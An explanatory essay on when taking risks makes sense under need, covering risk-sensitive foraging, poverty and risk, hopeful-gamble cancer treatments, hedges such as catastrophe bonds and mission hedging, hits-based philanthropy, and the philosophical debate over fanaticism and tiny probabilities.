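Suppose a bird can make three more feeder visits before dark and has two feeders to choose from. The steady feeder gives four seeds each time. The variable one gives either one seed or seven, with equal probability, so it also averages four. If the bird needs 13 seeds to survive the night, three visits to the steady feeder give it only 12, and it dies. Three visits to the variable feeder give it 3, 9, 15 or 21 seeds, and it gets at least 15 half the time. If it needs only 11 seeds, it always survives by using the steady feeder, but would still die half the time using the variable one.

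A bird that needs 13 seeds can improve its chances by deciding again after each visit. If it gets seven seeds on the first visit, it should move to the steady feeder, which will bring its total to 15. If it gets one seed, it needs 12 more and has to win twice in a row. Its chance of survival is therefore

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 62.5%.

Like a gambler with a target, the bird should stop taking risks once it no longer needs them.

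### What the juncos did, and other animals didn't

Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested this idea on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds. In their 1980 experiment, birds with plenty of energy preferred a steady feeder, while those short of energy preferred a variable one with the same average, according to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*. This fits the rule, but in *Risky Theories*, Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) point out a flaw in the experiment. To control how fast the birds ate, Caraco's team made them wait longer after a large reward than after a small one. The variable feeder therefore varied the waiting time as well as the food, and animals generally prefer variable delays whether or not they are hungry.

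Caraco's team dealt with this in 1990 by changing the temperature instead. A bird uses more energy in the cold, so the same number of seeds may be enough on a warm day but too few on a cold one. The juncos chose between a steady feeder, which gave four seeds on every visit, and a variable one, which gave either one or seven with equal probability. They preferred the steady feeder at 19°C and the variable one at 1°C.

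Most later experiments did not find this switch. In 2013 Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed 35 tests that changed how much energy the animals had to spare, and only 10 found the predicted switch (Houston and Rosenström, 2023, *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*). The true success rate may be lower, since journals are more likely to publish positive results, and failures became more common over time.

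A more recent rat experiment also gave the rule only partial support. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025), rats avoided variable food when they could travel quickly between patches. When travel took longer and food was harder to get, they spent equal time on variable and steady patches, so scarcity made them less cautious without making them prefer the gamble.

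Houston and Rosenström find another problem in the order of animals' choices. Under the rule, an animal should never give up on the variable source because of a loss, since a loss only increases its need. But monkeys and people often abandon a risky option after it fails, and rats tend to repeat one after it succeeds. In the example with three visits, a bird that behaved this way would do the opposite of what the rule prescribes after every result.

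One defence of the rule is that laboratory animals have to learn the odds by trial and error, and their evolved habits may suit a wilder environment than the one the experimenter had in mind. This is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to test. The arithmetic correctly shows what would help a bird that is about to starve. But the rule has a poor record of predicting what animals in general choose, though Caraco's juncos are an exception.

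### The desperation threshold

In 2021 the social scientists Benoît de Courson and Daniel Nettle used similar reasoning to explain why deprived places often have more crime and less trust. They assumed that people's first priority is to keep their resources above a "desperation threshold", the level at which they can just meet their basic needs. *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2026) notes that basic needs are not fully divisible. For example, a tenant who pays 90% of the rent can still lose the whole home.

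The model predicts that poverty can make people either more cautious or less. Suppose two tenants each owe $500 in rent tomorrow. One has $550 and should refuse a coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100, although it gains $25 on average, because a loss would put the home at risk. The other has $450 and should accept a toss that wins $60 or loses $100, although it loses $20 on average, because it gives an even chance of paying the rent. This assumes that the second tenant would otherwise lose the home and has no better use for the money.

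Almost all laboratory experiments support the model. Du Buisson de Courson reviews nine, in which participants typically had to reach a minimum score to earn money and chose between safer and riskier ways of getting points. In one, 115 Canadian students had to gather enough imaginary apples to "survive the week" and earn $2. The less likely they were to reach the total from a tree with a steady yield, the more often they chose one with a variable yield. Several experiments had fewer than ten participants, but the effects were large, and in most cases the same person's choices shifted as the requirement changed.

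The gamble usually helped in these games because the researchers had designed them so that the safe choice would fall short. The games show that people can follow the rule when told the threshold. In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (2023), players stole more points from each other when they were below the minimum, but the paper acknowledges that the worst they could suffer was losing a small bonus.

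The stakes are much higher in farming and herding. Howard Kunreuther and Gavin Wright compared farmers in twentieth-century Bangladesh and the nineteenth-century American South, who could grow food or a riskier crop to sell. Medium-sized farms planted less of the cash crop than large ones, as one would expect of people protecting their food supply. But the smallest farms, like the large ones, planted a high proportion of it. Ruth Mace found that African herding households with few animals kept only sheep and goats, which breed faster than camels but die more easily in a drought. Households with large herds kept mostly camels. Three of the four groups she studied clearly followed this pattern.

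These choices may well have served the poorest households. The cash crops often produced more on average, though their output also varied more, and Mace calculated that a very poor household should build up its flock before buying camels. But these choices are weak evidence that desperate people accept bad odds, because a farmer who chooses a crop with a higher average return may simply want that return.

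### Rich countries

*Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) tested the model where few people risk starvation, using monthly surveys of 472 French and British adults over a year. Participants chose between an imaginary 50% chance of €800 and sure amounts from €100 to €700. An answer counted as risk taking if the person accepted more than four of the seven gambles, which meant turning down at least one sure amount larger than the gamble's average payout of €400.

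| Group of answers | Risk takers | Refused every gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6% | 17.4% |
| Poorest 5% by income relative to unavoidable costs | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| Worst 5% by people's own sense of security | 12% | 23.7% |

As the model predicts, both extremes were more common among people with the least. However, the rise in risk taking was statistically clear only when the study measured how secure people felt, not their income or costs. The security measure combined how likely people thought they were to become destitute, lose their home or lose their job. Willingness to gamble fell as this sense of security fell, then rose again among roughly the least secure 4%.

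De Courson and colleagues suggest that people know more about their own needs and savings than an income survey can show. This is plausible, but panic could also make someone exaggerate their danger and want to gamble. Participants also tended to become more cautious when their income fell relative to their costs. So the study supports the idea that poor people differ widely in how they treat risk, but gives only limited evidence of a threshold at which they start to gamble. Because the gambles were imaginary and at even odds, the study also cannot show whether anyone would have benefited from gambling or accepted a long shot.

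Akesaka and colleagues found that older Americans who depend on Social Security were more willing to take risks shortly before a payment arrived, when money was shortest. The timing of payments is unrelated to personality, so this is better evidence that need itself changes people's choices.

Desperate gambles seem to be uncommon. For *Living on the Edge* (2026), Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people on very low incomes in France. Most of those just above the threshold put safety first. Risky or antisocial acts, such as stealing, appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship with no outside support. When money ran out, people usually turned to family, friends or public services. That help leaves people better off than their bank balance suggests, so fewer of them have little to lose.

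### Patients who prefer the long shot

Seriously ill patients face a similar choice when a treatment offers a chance of longer life. In 2012 the health economist Darius Lakdawalla and colleagues published a survey of patients with melanoma, breast cancer and other solid tumours. The patients chose between a treatment with a fairly predictable effect on survival and one with a similar average effect but a chance of much longer life. The researchers called the second a "hopeful gamble", and 77% of the patients preferred it.

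Suppose one treatment gives every patient 12 months to live. Another gives 10% of patients 75 months and the rest 5 months, which also averages 12. A mother who wants to see her child finish school in three years has no chance with the first treatment and a 10% chance with the second. But if she wants to attend a wedding in eight months, she is certain to live that long with the first treatment and has only a 10% chance with the second. Like the junco, she should choose the option that gives her the better chance of surviving until the date she needs to reach.

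Lakdawalla and colleagues argued that health systems that judge drugs by average survival overlook something patients value, and should be willing to pay more for treatments that offer this kind of hope. But the survey recorded what patients said about hypothetical treatments, not what they chose when their lives depended on it. Houston and Rosenström also note that people tend to give too much weight to rare outcomes when someone describes the odds to them, as happens in a survey. Some patients may have liked the long shot because they felt a 10% chance was larger than it is.

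Adding a separate value for hope would count the same benefit twice, because expected utility already allows for a patient who values the later years more than the next few months. Whether a health service should pay extra is a separate question, because the money could treat other patients.

People can respect the preference for the gamble without believing that it makes patients live longer. In the example, both treatments give the same average survival, and 90% of patients who choose the gamble die seven months sooner than they would have on the safer drug.

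## How does a hedge differ from a long-odds gamble?

The bettors, birds and patients in these studies already needed a good result when they took a risk. Often, though, the need itself is uncertain. A household does not know whether its house will burn down this year, and a government does not know whether a hurricane will strike. A bet is then worth more if it pays out when the need arises, as a hedge does.

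### What a small contract is worth

If a payout is too small to change how much good an extra dollar does, the contract's worth is

sum over all circumstances of (probability × value of an extra dollar × payout).

Suppose a house has a 1 in 100 chance of burning down this year, and an extra dollar is worth 5 to its owner after a fire and 1 otherwise. A contract that pays $100 after a fire is worth 0.01 × 5 × 100 = 5. A lottery ticket also pays $100 with probability 0.01, but its result doesn't depend on whether the house burns down. An extra dollar is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04 on average, so the ticket is worth 0.01 × 1.04 × 100 = 1.04.

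A fair price for either is $1, and a dollar is worth 1.04 to the owner on average, so the ticket breaks even while the contract gains 3.96. At a fair price, the gain equals the covariance between the payout and the value of a dollar, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. The covariance is zero for an unrelated gamble. It is negative for an employee who puts their savings into their employer's shares, because they may lose the savings and the job at the same time.

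The owner could pay up to $4.81 for the fire contract, which amounts to a house take of 79%. A hedge can therefore be worth buying at a price that would ruin an ordinary gambler.

### A ticket and a contract for the same rescue

A million dollars is a large payout to someone with $1,000. If the rescue works only once funding reaches a certain level, even an unrelated gamble can be worthwhile, but a hedge can be much better.

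Suppose a danger arises with probability 0.1, and the rescue then costs $1,000,000. A fair $1,000 lottery ticket wins that sum with probability 0.001. Nine in ten wins come when there is no danger, so the ticket funds a needed rescue with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. A fair $1,000 contract that pays $1,000,000 only if the danger arises also pays with probability 0.001, but the rescue is needed whenever it pays, so the contract is ten times as likely to fund a needed rescue.

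The contract is both a hedge and a long-odds bet. A contract that paid $1,000,000 whenever the danger arose would cost $100,000 at a fair price. The agent instead spends $1,000 on a contract that pays the same amount only if the danger arises and a further condition is met, such as winning a 1-in-100 draw. This contract pays nothing 999 times in 1,000, and even when the danger arises it pays nothing 99 times in 100. The agent could use the $1,000 to buy a contract that pays $10,000 whenever the danger arises, but that would not pay for any part of the rescue.

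The contract has a tenfold advantage because the danger has a one in ten chance of occurring. If the danger were certain, the ticket and the contract would be equally good. Fred Smith's fuel bill was already due, so no hedge at the same price could have beaten a fair game of blackjack. The advantage also shrinks if the money is useful when the danger doesn't occur. If $1,000,000 could do a tenth as much good in that case as the rescue, the ticket's expected value would be 0.00019 of a rescue, and the contract would be about five times as good. The gap would narrow further if a winner could save the money for a danger in a later year.

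### Insurance, options and catastrophe bonds

Ordinary insurance is the most familiar hedge. It works well for house fires because insurers can estimate the odds, and few houses burn down in the same year.

Investors can hedge against rarer events by buying put options that are "far out of the money", meaning that the fixed selling price is well below today's price. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and an option to sell it at 70 costs $0.50. If the index falls to 50, the option pays $20, or 40 times its price, but it pays nothing if the index stays above 70. The option is a hedge for a charity whose donors stop giving in a crash, but only a long-odds gamble for a speculator whose need for money is no greater in a crash.

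Governments can hedge against disasters with catastrophe bonds. Investors hand over money at the start and earn interest plus a premium that the government pays. If a specified disaster happens, the government keeps some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back.

Jamaica had $150 million of this cover when Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025. The payout depended on the storm's central pressure and path, not on the damage, so nobody had to add up losses first. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, checked the measurements, and the World Bank (2025), which had issued the bond, announced a full payout on 7 November. The government's chief fiscal economist said the money helped to restore electricity (Evans, 2026, *Jamaica's parametric cat bond payout funded electricity restoration*).

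Such payouts are rare. The previous full payout on a weather bond followed Hurricane Ian in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Jamaica Cat Bond Headed for Full Payout, World Bank Says* (2025). The average premium was about 5.2% a year in early 2026, down from 11% in early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022*. At 5.2%, $150 million of cover costs $7.8 million a year, so a full payout returns about 19 times that year's premium.

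If the chance of a payout were 3% a year, the expected payout would be $4.5 million and the house take about 42%. The bond would then be worthwhile if a dollar did at least 1.73 times as much good after the hurricane as on average, which seems likely for a country without electricity. Jamaica evidently thought the cover was worth having, because it took out a larger bond, for $200 million, in May 2026.

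A bond whose trigger is based on measurements can also fail to pay after a real disaster. Hurricane Beryl damaged Jamaica in July 2024, but its pressure was not low enough to trigger a payout. Jamaica therefore combines its bond with budget reserves, pre-arranged credit and a regional insurance scheme, as the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes.

### Investing in the problem

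A charitable foundation can hedge against the growth of the problem it fights. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017; published in an economics journal in 2019) suggests that a foundation fighting lung cancer might hold more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. If smoking increases, the shares should rise, giving the foundation more to spend when there are more smokers to help. Roth Tran calls this "mission hedging".

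Suppose there will be either 1 million or 3 million smokers, with equal probability, and each $1 million of advertising persuades 1% of them to quit. A foundation that keeps $1 million in cash helps 10,000 or 30,000 people, an average of 20,000. If it instead buys tobacco shares, it has $500,000 when there are 1 million smokers and $1.5 million when there are 3 million. It then helps 5,000 or 45,000 people, an average of 25,000, even though its average wealth is still $1 million.

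In Roth Tran's model, moving a little money from one investment to another changes the expected good by

average value of a dollar × difference in average returns + covariance between the value of a dollar and the difference in returns.

The hedge benefits from covariance in the same way that the householder benefits from fire insurance, but poor returns can cancel this gain. In the smoking example, the hedge stops being worthwhile if tobacco shares leave the foundation with, on average, over 20% less money than cash would.

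The gain also depends on a dollar doing more good when the problem is larger. This is true of advertising that persuades a fixed share of smokers, and of habitat protection if losing the last of a species' habitat does more harm than losing the first part. But a clinic that treats one patient per $1,000, however many are waiting, gains nothing from receiving its money when the queue is longest. If the problem becomes hopeless as it grows, the foundation should do the reverse and hold investments that pay when the problem is small. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* treats both strategies as cases of one rule, which is to have more money when giving is most cost-effective.

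Buying tobacco shares could help the tobacco company, though probably not by much. In a model Roth Tran cites, a boycott by ethical investors makes a polluting firm invest in cleaner technology only if they account for at least 20% of the investment in the firm. Few foundations come close to that. Offending donors is a more practical worry for some, but 64% of American private foundations took no donations in 2011. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that such hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A university with broad aims has little reason to hedge against climate change with oil shares.

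The harder task is finding an investment that closely tracks the problem. In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, Dickens (2022) considered donors who fund AI safety research and might buy shares in AI companies in case progress is faster than expected. Across American industries, the average correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was only 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI tests, only slightly higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Dickens found that, with correlations this low, donors would usually do better with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money.

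AI was then a small part of the business of companies such as Google, so the correlation may well be stronger now. But a donor should compare the hedge with an ordinary fund, whose returns may track the problem almost as well with less risk.

AI shares may also protect households whose income AI threatens. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model that AI agents built from Chen's outline. In its main example, a breakthrough raises total consumption by 50% but halves one household's share, leaving it 25% poorer. AI companies' dividends more than triple, so their shares pay more when the household needs money. The hedge is worth less if the breakthrough may also kill everyone, because nobody would be left to spend the dividends.

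### When the payout fails or comes too late

A hedge works only if its seller can still pay after the event it covers. In 2008 the insurer AIG, which had sold protection against losses on mortgage bonds, could not meet its obligations when the housing market fell, and the American government had to lend it up to $85 billion. In the million-dollar example, suppose the seller has a 40% chance of going bankrupt if the danger arises. The contract's chance of funding the rescue then falls from 0.001 to 0.0006, which is still six times the unrelated ticket's chance, assuming the ticket's seller can pay. Catastrophe bonds largely avoid this problem by collecting investors' money before any disaster.

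Money can also arrive too late. Jamaica's regional insurer confirmed a payout of $70.8 million within days of Hurricane Melissa, and another $21.1 million for heavy rain soon afterwards, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025). The bond money was due by 1 December, according to Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout*. A month is too long to wait for emergency food, though it is acceptable for rebuilding a power network.

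Delay is worse when the rescue has to prevent a disaster. Money to strengthen a dam is no use after the dam bursts. The contract would have to pay out on an early sign of danger, such as a high water level, so it would sometimes pay out on a false alarm or miss a sudden failure. Mission hedging has an advantage here because an investment that gains value as the problem grows can pay out before the disaster.

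### Betting on the end of the world

Nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. *Betting on bad futures* explains a solution that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012. The optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world still exists on the agreed date.

The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who fears that AI will destroy humanity. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under these terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

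Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, so Caplan regards this mainly as a bet that interest rates will stay lower than that. This is sensible, because his other investments would also be worthless after the end of the world, so the risk of extinction gives no reason to prefer them to the bet. Yudkowsky would not have to repay an ordinary loan in that case either, so a loan would have been cheaper than the bet if he could have borrowed until 2030 at less than 5.5% above inflation. A commenter on Jones's post at Econlib (2012) also noted that long-term debt would serve the same purpose. The bet therefore adds little to what the two men have said themselves about how likely they think extinction is.

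Prepayment could still help to fund a rescue, because the pessimist can spend the $100 on trying to prevent the disaster before the debt falls due in 2030. The pessimist won't have to repay it if everyone is dead by then, only if the attempt succeeds or was never needed.

The optimist will bet only as much as they trust the pessimist to repay. Under the 2017 terms, Yudkowsky's heir takes on the debt only after inheriting more than $200 from him. For a large bet, the optimist would want collateral, but a pessimist who had to set aside $200 to receive $100 would have less money to spend than before.

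In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a similar bet with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years means a return of at least 19% a year, so an ordinary loan would probably have been much cheaper. Caplan argues that people who truly expected AI to kill everyone would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. But someone who puts the chance at 50% also has an even chance of surviving with the debt, when each dollar would matter a great deal to them.

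### One long shot or many

Someone who cannot improve the odds of one attempt may be able to make several. If N independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give about a 65% chance of at least one success. When each attempt has a small chance p of success, 1/p attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one, and raising that to 95% takes about three times as many attempts.

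Splitting a fixed sum across several lottery tickets doesn't raise the chance of winning. A fair $10,000 ticket wins $1,000,000 with probability 0.01. Ten fair $1,000 tickets for the same prize, in separate draws, win at least once with probability 0.00996, which is slightly lower because they occasionally win twice. Spreading money across projects helps when a single project can't use all of it well. For example, a research team with ten times the budget is rarely ten times as likely to succeed.

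The formula also requires the attempts to be independent. Suppose ten projects all rely on one scientific theory, which has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has an even chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 10% chance. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now

0.2 × (1 − 0.5^10),

or just under 20%, compared with 65% for independent projects. No number of extra projects based on the same theory can raise it above 20%.

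The average number of successes is one in both cases, so correlation makes no difference on average to a donor who values each success equally. It matters a lot to a rescuer who needs only one success, because the successes cluster and the extra ones are wasted. If the rescue needed five successes, correlation would help, raising the chance of getting them from about 0.2% to 12%.

### Hits-based giving

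Open Philanthropy, one of the largest American charitable funders, has built its approach on long shots. In a 2016 essay, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky said that it was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough. He would consider a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as promising as one certain to prevent 500. He called this "hits-based giving", by analogy with venture capital, in which a few huge successes pay for many failures. His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill.

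At an Open Philanthropy (2017) event, Karnofsky described a donor who makes ten big bets, of which nine fail and one does extremely well. If each bet has a 10% chance, one success in ten is the average result, but all ten would fail 35% of the time even if the bets were independent. The donor would need 29 independent bets for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Small donors are in a worse position. Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, notes that only about 4% of venture investments return more than ten times the money. At that rate, a donor who makes five grants has an 82% chance of getting no return that large, and would need to make 17 for one to be more likely than not. Lewars recommends giving through funds that make many grants, and acknowledges running one.

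Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, makes more than enough grants to expect at least one hit. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, including $157 million for technical AI safety research across more than 200 grants, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If each of those grants had an independent 4% chance of a hit, the chance of no hits would be about 1 in 3,500. The greater danger is that many of them could fail together because they share an assumption, such as that AI companies will use the results.

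Karnofsky argued in his essay that a funder who refused advice from friends with similar values and ways of thinking would lose some of the best ideas. That may be right for any single grant, but advisers who think alike can make the same mistake across many grants, so those grants may fail together.

The funder does spread its bets in other ways. It has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and it divides its money between different views of what matters most, including one that gives weight to animals. A campaign for better conditions for farm animals can succeed even if the funder is wrong about AI. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification* acknowledges that dividing the money does less good if one view leads to far better opportunities than the rest.

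*Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's current statement of its approach, lists several hits. The funder backed David Baker's work on protein design before he won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and its grantees persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. The page also lists disappointments. Research on gene drives, which spread engineered genes through wild mosquitoes, has not yet saved lives from malaria, and Congress never approved most of the pandemic funding that Coefficient Giving's grantees sought.

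These lists show that some of the bets paid off, but not what share did. An EA Forum post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 for a study to find out. A hit rate would be the best test of whether the funder's estimates are realistic.

The funder has become more careful about risk. It now says its estimates are more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic, which is a reason to prefer safer grants when a risky one looks only slightly better. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, used to think the best grants would be either very safe or very risky, but writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that good grants have turned up across the whole range of risk, including policy work with moderate odds.

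Donors' wealth can link projects that otherwise have nothing in common. Lewars points out that many donors in effective altruism hold shares in AI companies, often in just one. If those shares crash, many charities will lose funding together, so each remaining dollar will do more good. For someone who funds malaria nets, keeping the shares is the opposite of a hedge. For someone who funds AI safety, the shares may also rise when AI is advancing quickly and the work is most urgent, so that donor has to judge which effect is larger.

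## How much should a tiny chance of a huge payoff count?

A large funder can back so many long shots that at least one will probably succeed, but someone who can place only one bet has to decide how much a small chance of a rescue is worth by itself. Philosophers disagree about how much.

### Plans with the same two endings

Suppose an agent can bet $1,000 on a rescue in two ways. One bet works with probability 0.001 and the other with probability 0.0006. Success brings the same rescue with either bet, and failure loses the same $1,000. The agent should take the first bet, whether they are bold or cautious, because it makes the rescue more likely and failure no worse.

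Stochastic dominance is the general principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, finds this overwhelmingly plausible, and it is compatible with risk aversion. It allows a gambler who needs a fixed sum, and has no use for a smaller one, to compare strategies by their chance of success alone.

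However, the endings must be the same. If the agent could give the $1,000 to a charity instead, there is a third ending, in which the rescue doesn't happen but the charity does some good. The serious disagreement is about long shots that give up a smaller but certain good.

### One life or a 1% chance of a thousand

In *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares saving one person for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten people on average, but 99 times in 100 it saves nobody. Carlsmith argues that the gamble is still the better choice.

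Suppose 1,000 people are drowning, and the safe option saves one of them at random, giving each a 0.1% chance of survival. The gamble gives each a 1% chance, so all 1,000 would want the rescuer to take it.

Carlsmith also imagines an urn with 100 numbered balls, where drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. Bob, one of the 1,000, doesn't care whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him, since they are equally likely. So the rescuer can move Bob to ball 2, then move other people in the same way until each ball saves ten. The rescuer now saves ten people whichever ball is drawn, which is clearly better than saving one.

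Another argument starts with a rescuer who is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or none. Over seven tosses in a row, this rescuer should be indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 1 in 128 chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 has better odds and a larger prize, so the rescuer should prefer it to saving one person for certain.

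Someone who dislikes risk can object to the urn argument. Moving Bob to ball 2 leaves his chances unchanged but lowers the chance that nobody survives. A rescuer who badly wants to save at least one person will see that as an improvement. The drowning case is harder to reject, but it works only when the same people stand to gain from both options. If the safe option would save a child with malaria and the gamble would save 1,000 earthquake victims, the child has good reason to object to the gamble.

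Carlsmith adds that losing a reasonable gamble is still a loss. A rescuer who accepts long odds should keep trying to improve them, and shouldn't use them as an advance excuse for failing.

### Trading odds for a bigger prize

The same reasoning can lead to accepting much longer odds. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

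After ten swaps, the ticket gives a 99% chance of ten billion years of life, which looks like an excellent bargain. The chance falls below 1 in 1,000 after about 6,900 swaps. After 50,000, it is below 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

Each swap seems to be an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. One response is to accept the last ticket. This is fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness. Another response is to refuse one of the swaps, and so hold that no prize, however large, can make up for some tiny drop in probability. The remaining response is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

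Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. In one of his examples, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bed nets, which would save one person from malaria, or on research that might let minds live blissfully on an exotic form of matter in the far future. The research could have a 1 in 10^100 chance of success and still be the better choice, if enough lives depend on it.

Expected value theory implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit. But the argument from repeated swaps only requires people to keep accepting slightly lower odds for much larger prizes, not to maximise expected value. Wilkinson acknowledges that many people would rather refuse one of the swaps than accept fanaticism.

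He answers that people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than an operation with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million. These are good reasons to distrust a quick refusal. But people can also give rare outcomes too much weight, as Houston and Rosenström noted, so distrusting intuition isn't by itself a reason to take the gamble.

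### Lives on a distant planet

A stronger argument for fanaticism uses events that the agent cannot affect. The introductory article *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a general version, which is easier to follow with small numbers.

Suppose you can create one happy life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. A distant planet has a 10% chance of being empty and, for each number from one to ten, a 9% chance of having that many happy lives. Your gamble pays off exactly when the planet is empty. The total number of happy lives, counting those you create and those on the planet, is then as follows.

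| Total happy lives | Chance if you choose the sure life | Chance if you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best, so it is better by stochastic dominance. If the distant planet is irrelevant to what you should do, the gamble must also be better when you ignore the planet. With a longer list of possible populations, the same steps show that a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,001 happy lives is better than one happy life for certain. They also work for any smaller chance if the payoff is large enough.

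To reject the conclusion, you have to give up stochastic dominance or let your choice depend on a planet you cannot affect. Either seems unreasonable, but stochastic dominance conflicts with the principle of ignoring such planets when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes.

The St Petersburg game is such a gamble. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and creates two happy lives if this takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. A reduced game that always creates one life fewer is plainly worse. So if each planet's result is irrelevant to the other's, playing the full game on each of two planets should be better than playing the reduced game on both.

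But the games can be linked so that the totals match. One coin determines the result of both full games, which together create 4, 8 or 16 lives, and so on. For the reduced games, a second coin determines which planet gets a single life, and the other planet gets one life fewer than twice the prize from a single full game. Each planet then has the right chances for a reduced game, and the two planets' total is the same as in the full games, so the supposedly better pair of full games is exactly as good as the reduced pair.

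A defender of fanaticism can limit the irrelevance principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, since the argument needs only these. That avoids the contradiction, but the principle is less convincing if it fails for gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

### The price of accepting every long shot

Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism has its own strange results. One can design a game in which each prize is so large that a fanatic prefers the game's small chance of winning it to getting the previous prize for certain. The fanatic then values the game above every prize it can pay, so whatever they win, they would rather give it back and play again.

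Infinite prizes cause a more practical problem. If some finite prize is large enough to justify a gamble, an infinite prize at the same odds must justify it too. A fanatic should therefore give up any finite good for any chance of an infinite one. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued similarly that a chance of eternal life outweighs every earthly good.

Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that it would be suspiciously convenient if every action were exactly as likely to lose an infinite good as to gain it, so that the chances always cancelled out. If they didn't cancel exactly, a fanatic would have to spend their life looking for tiny differences between them.

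*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), a work on comparing infinite goods, suggests that the solution may be a limit on how much morality can demand. The gamble might be the better option even if no one has a duty to take it. Donors would then not be required to sacrifice everything for a remote chance, but this doesn't help a donor who is willing to make the sacrifice and wants to know which option does more good.

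### Ignoring small chances

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) distinguishes several ways to reject fanaticism. People can ignore small probabilities, hold that value itself has an upper limit, or put a limit only on the utility that guides their choices.

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities. One recent defender of this idea, the philosopher Nicholas Smith, argues that people have limited time and cannot work out probabilities with perfect precision, so a usable rule must tolerate small errors. He concludes that if people may ignore events with probability zero, they may also ignore events with a probability very close to zero.

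Wilkinson replies that the cut-off is itself a rule, so it should tolerate small errors too. Someone allowed to ignore probabilities below one in a million would then be allowed to ignore those below two in a million, then three, and eventually all of them. Smith can avoid this by setting the cut-off for each gamble below the probability of its least likely outcome, at least when there are finitely many outcomes. But such a cut-off never excludes the long shot, so it is compatible with fanaticism.

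Bradley Monton, another defender, points out that maximising expected value pays off reliably only over a very long series of choices. People don't live long enough to expect a win from bets with tiny chances. Wilkinson thinks this argument has some force when people choose for themselves, but replies that the world's future depends on choices by a great many people. If a thousand agents each take a 1 in 1,000 chance of funding a separate rescue, at least one will probably succeed, but if each ignores chances below 1 in 500, nobody bets and no rescue happens.

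A simple cut-off also gives different answers depending on how finely someone divides the outcomes. A person with a 50% chance of ten happy years could spend them in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off, and it would be absurd to ignore them all.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. The agent ignores only the very best and very worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This also lets the agent prefer a 0.001 chance of a rescue to a 0.0006 chance when both are below the cut-off.

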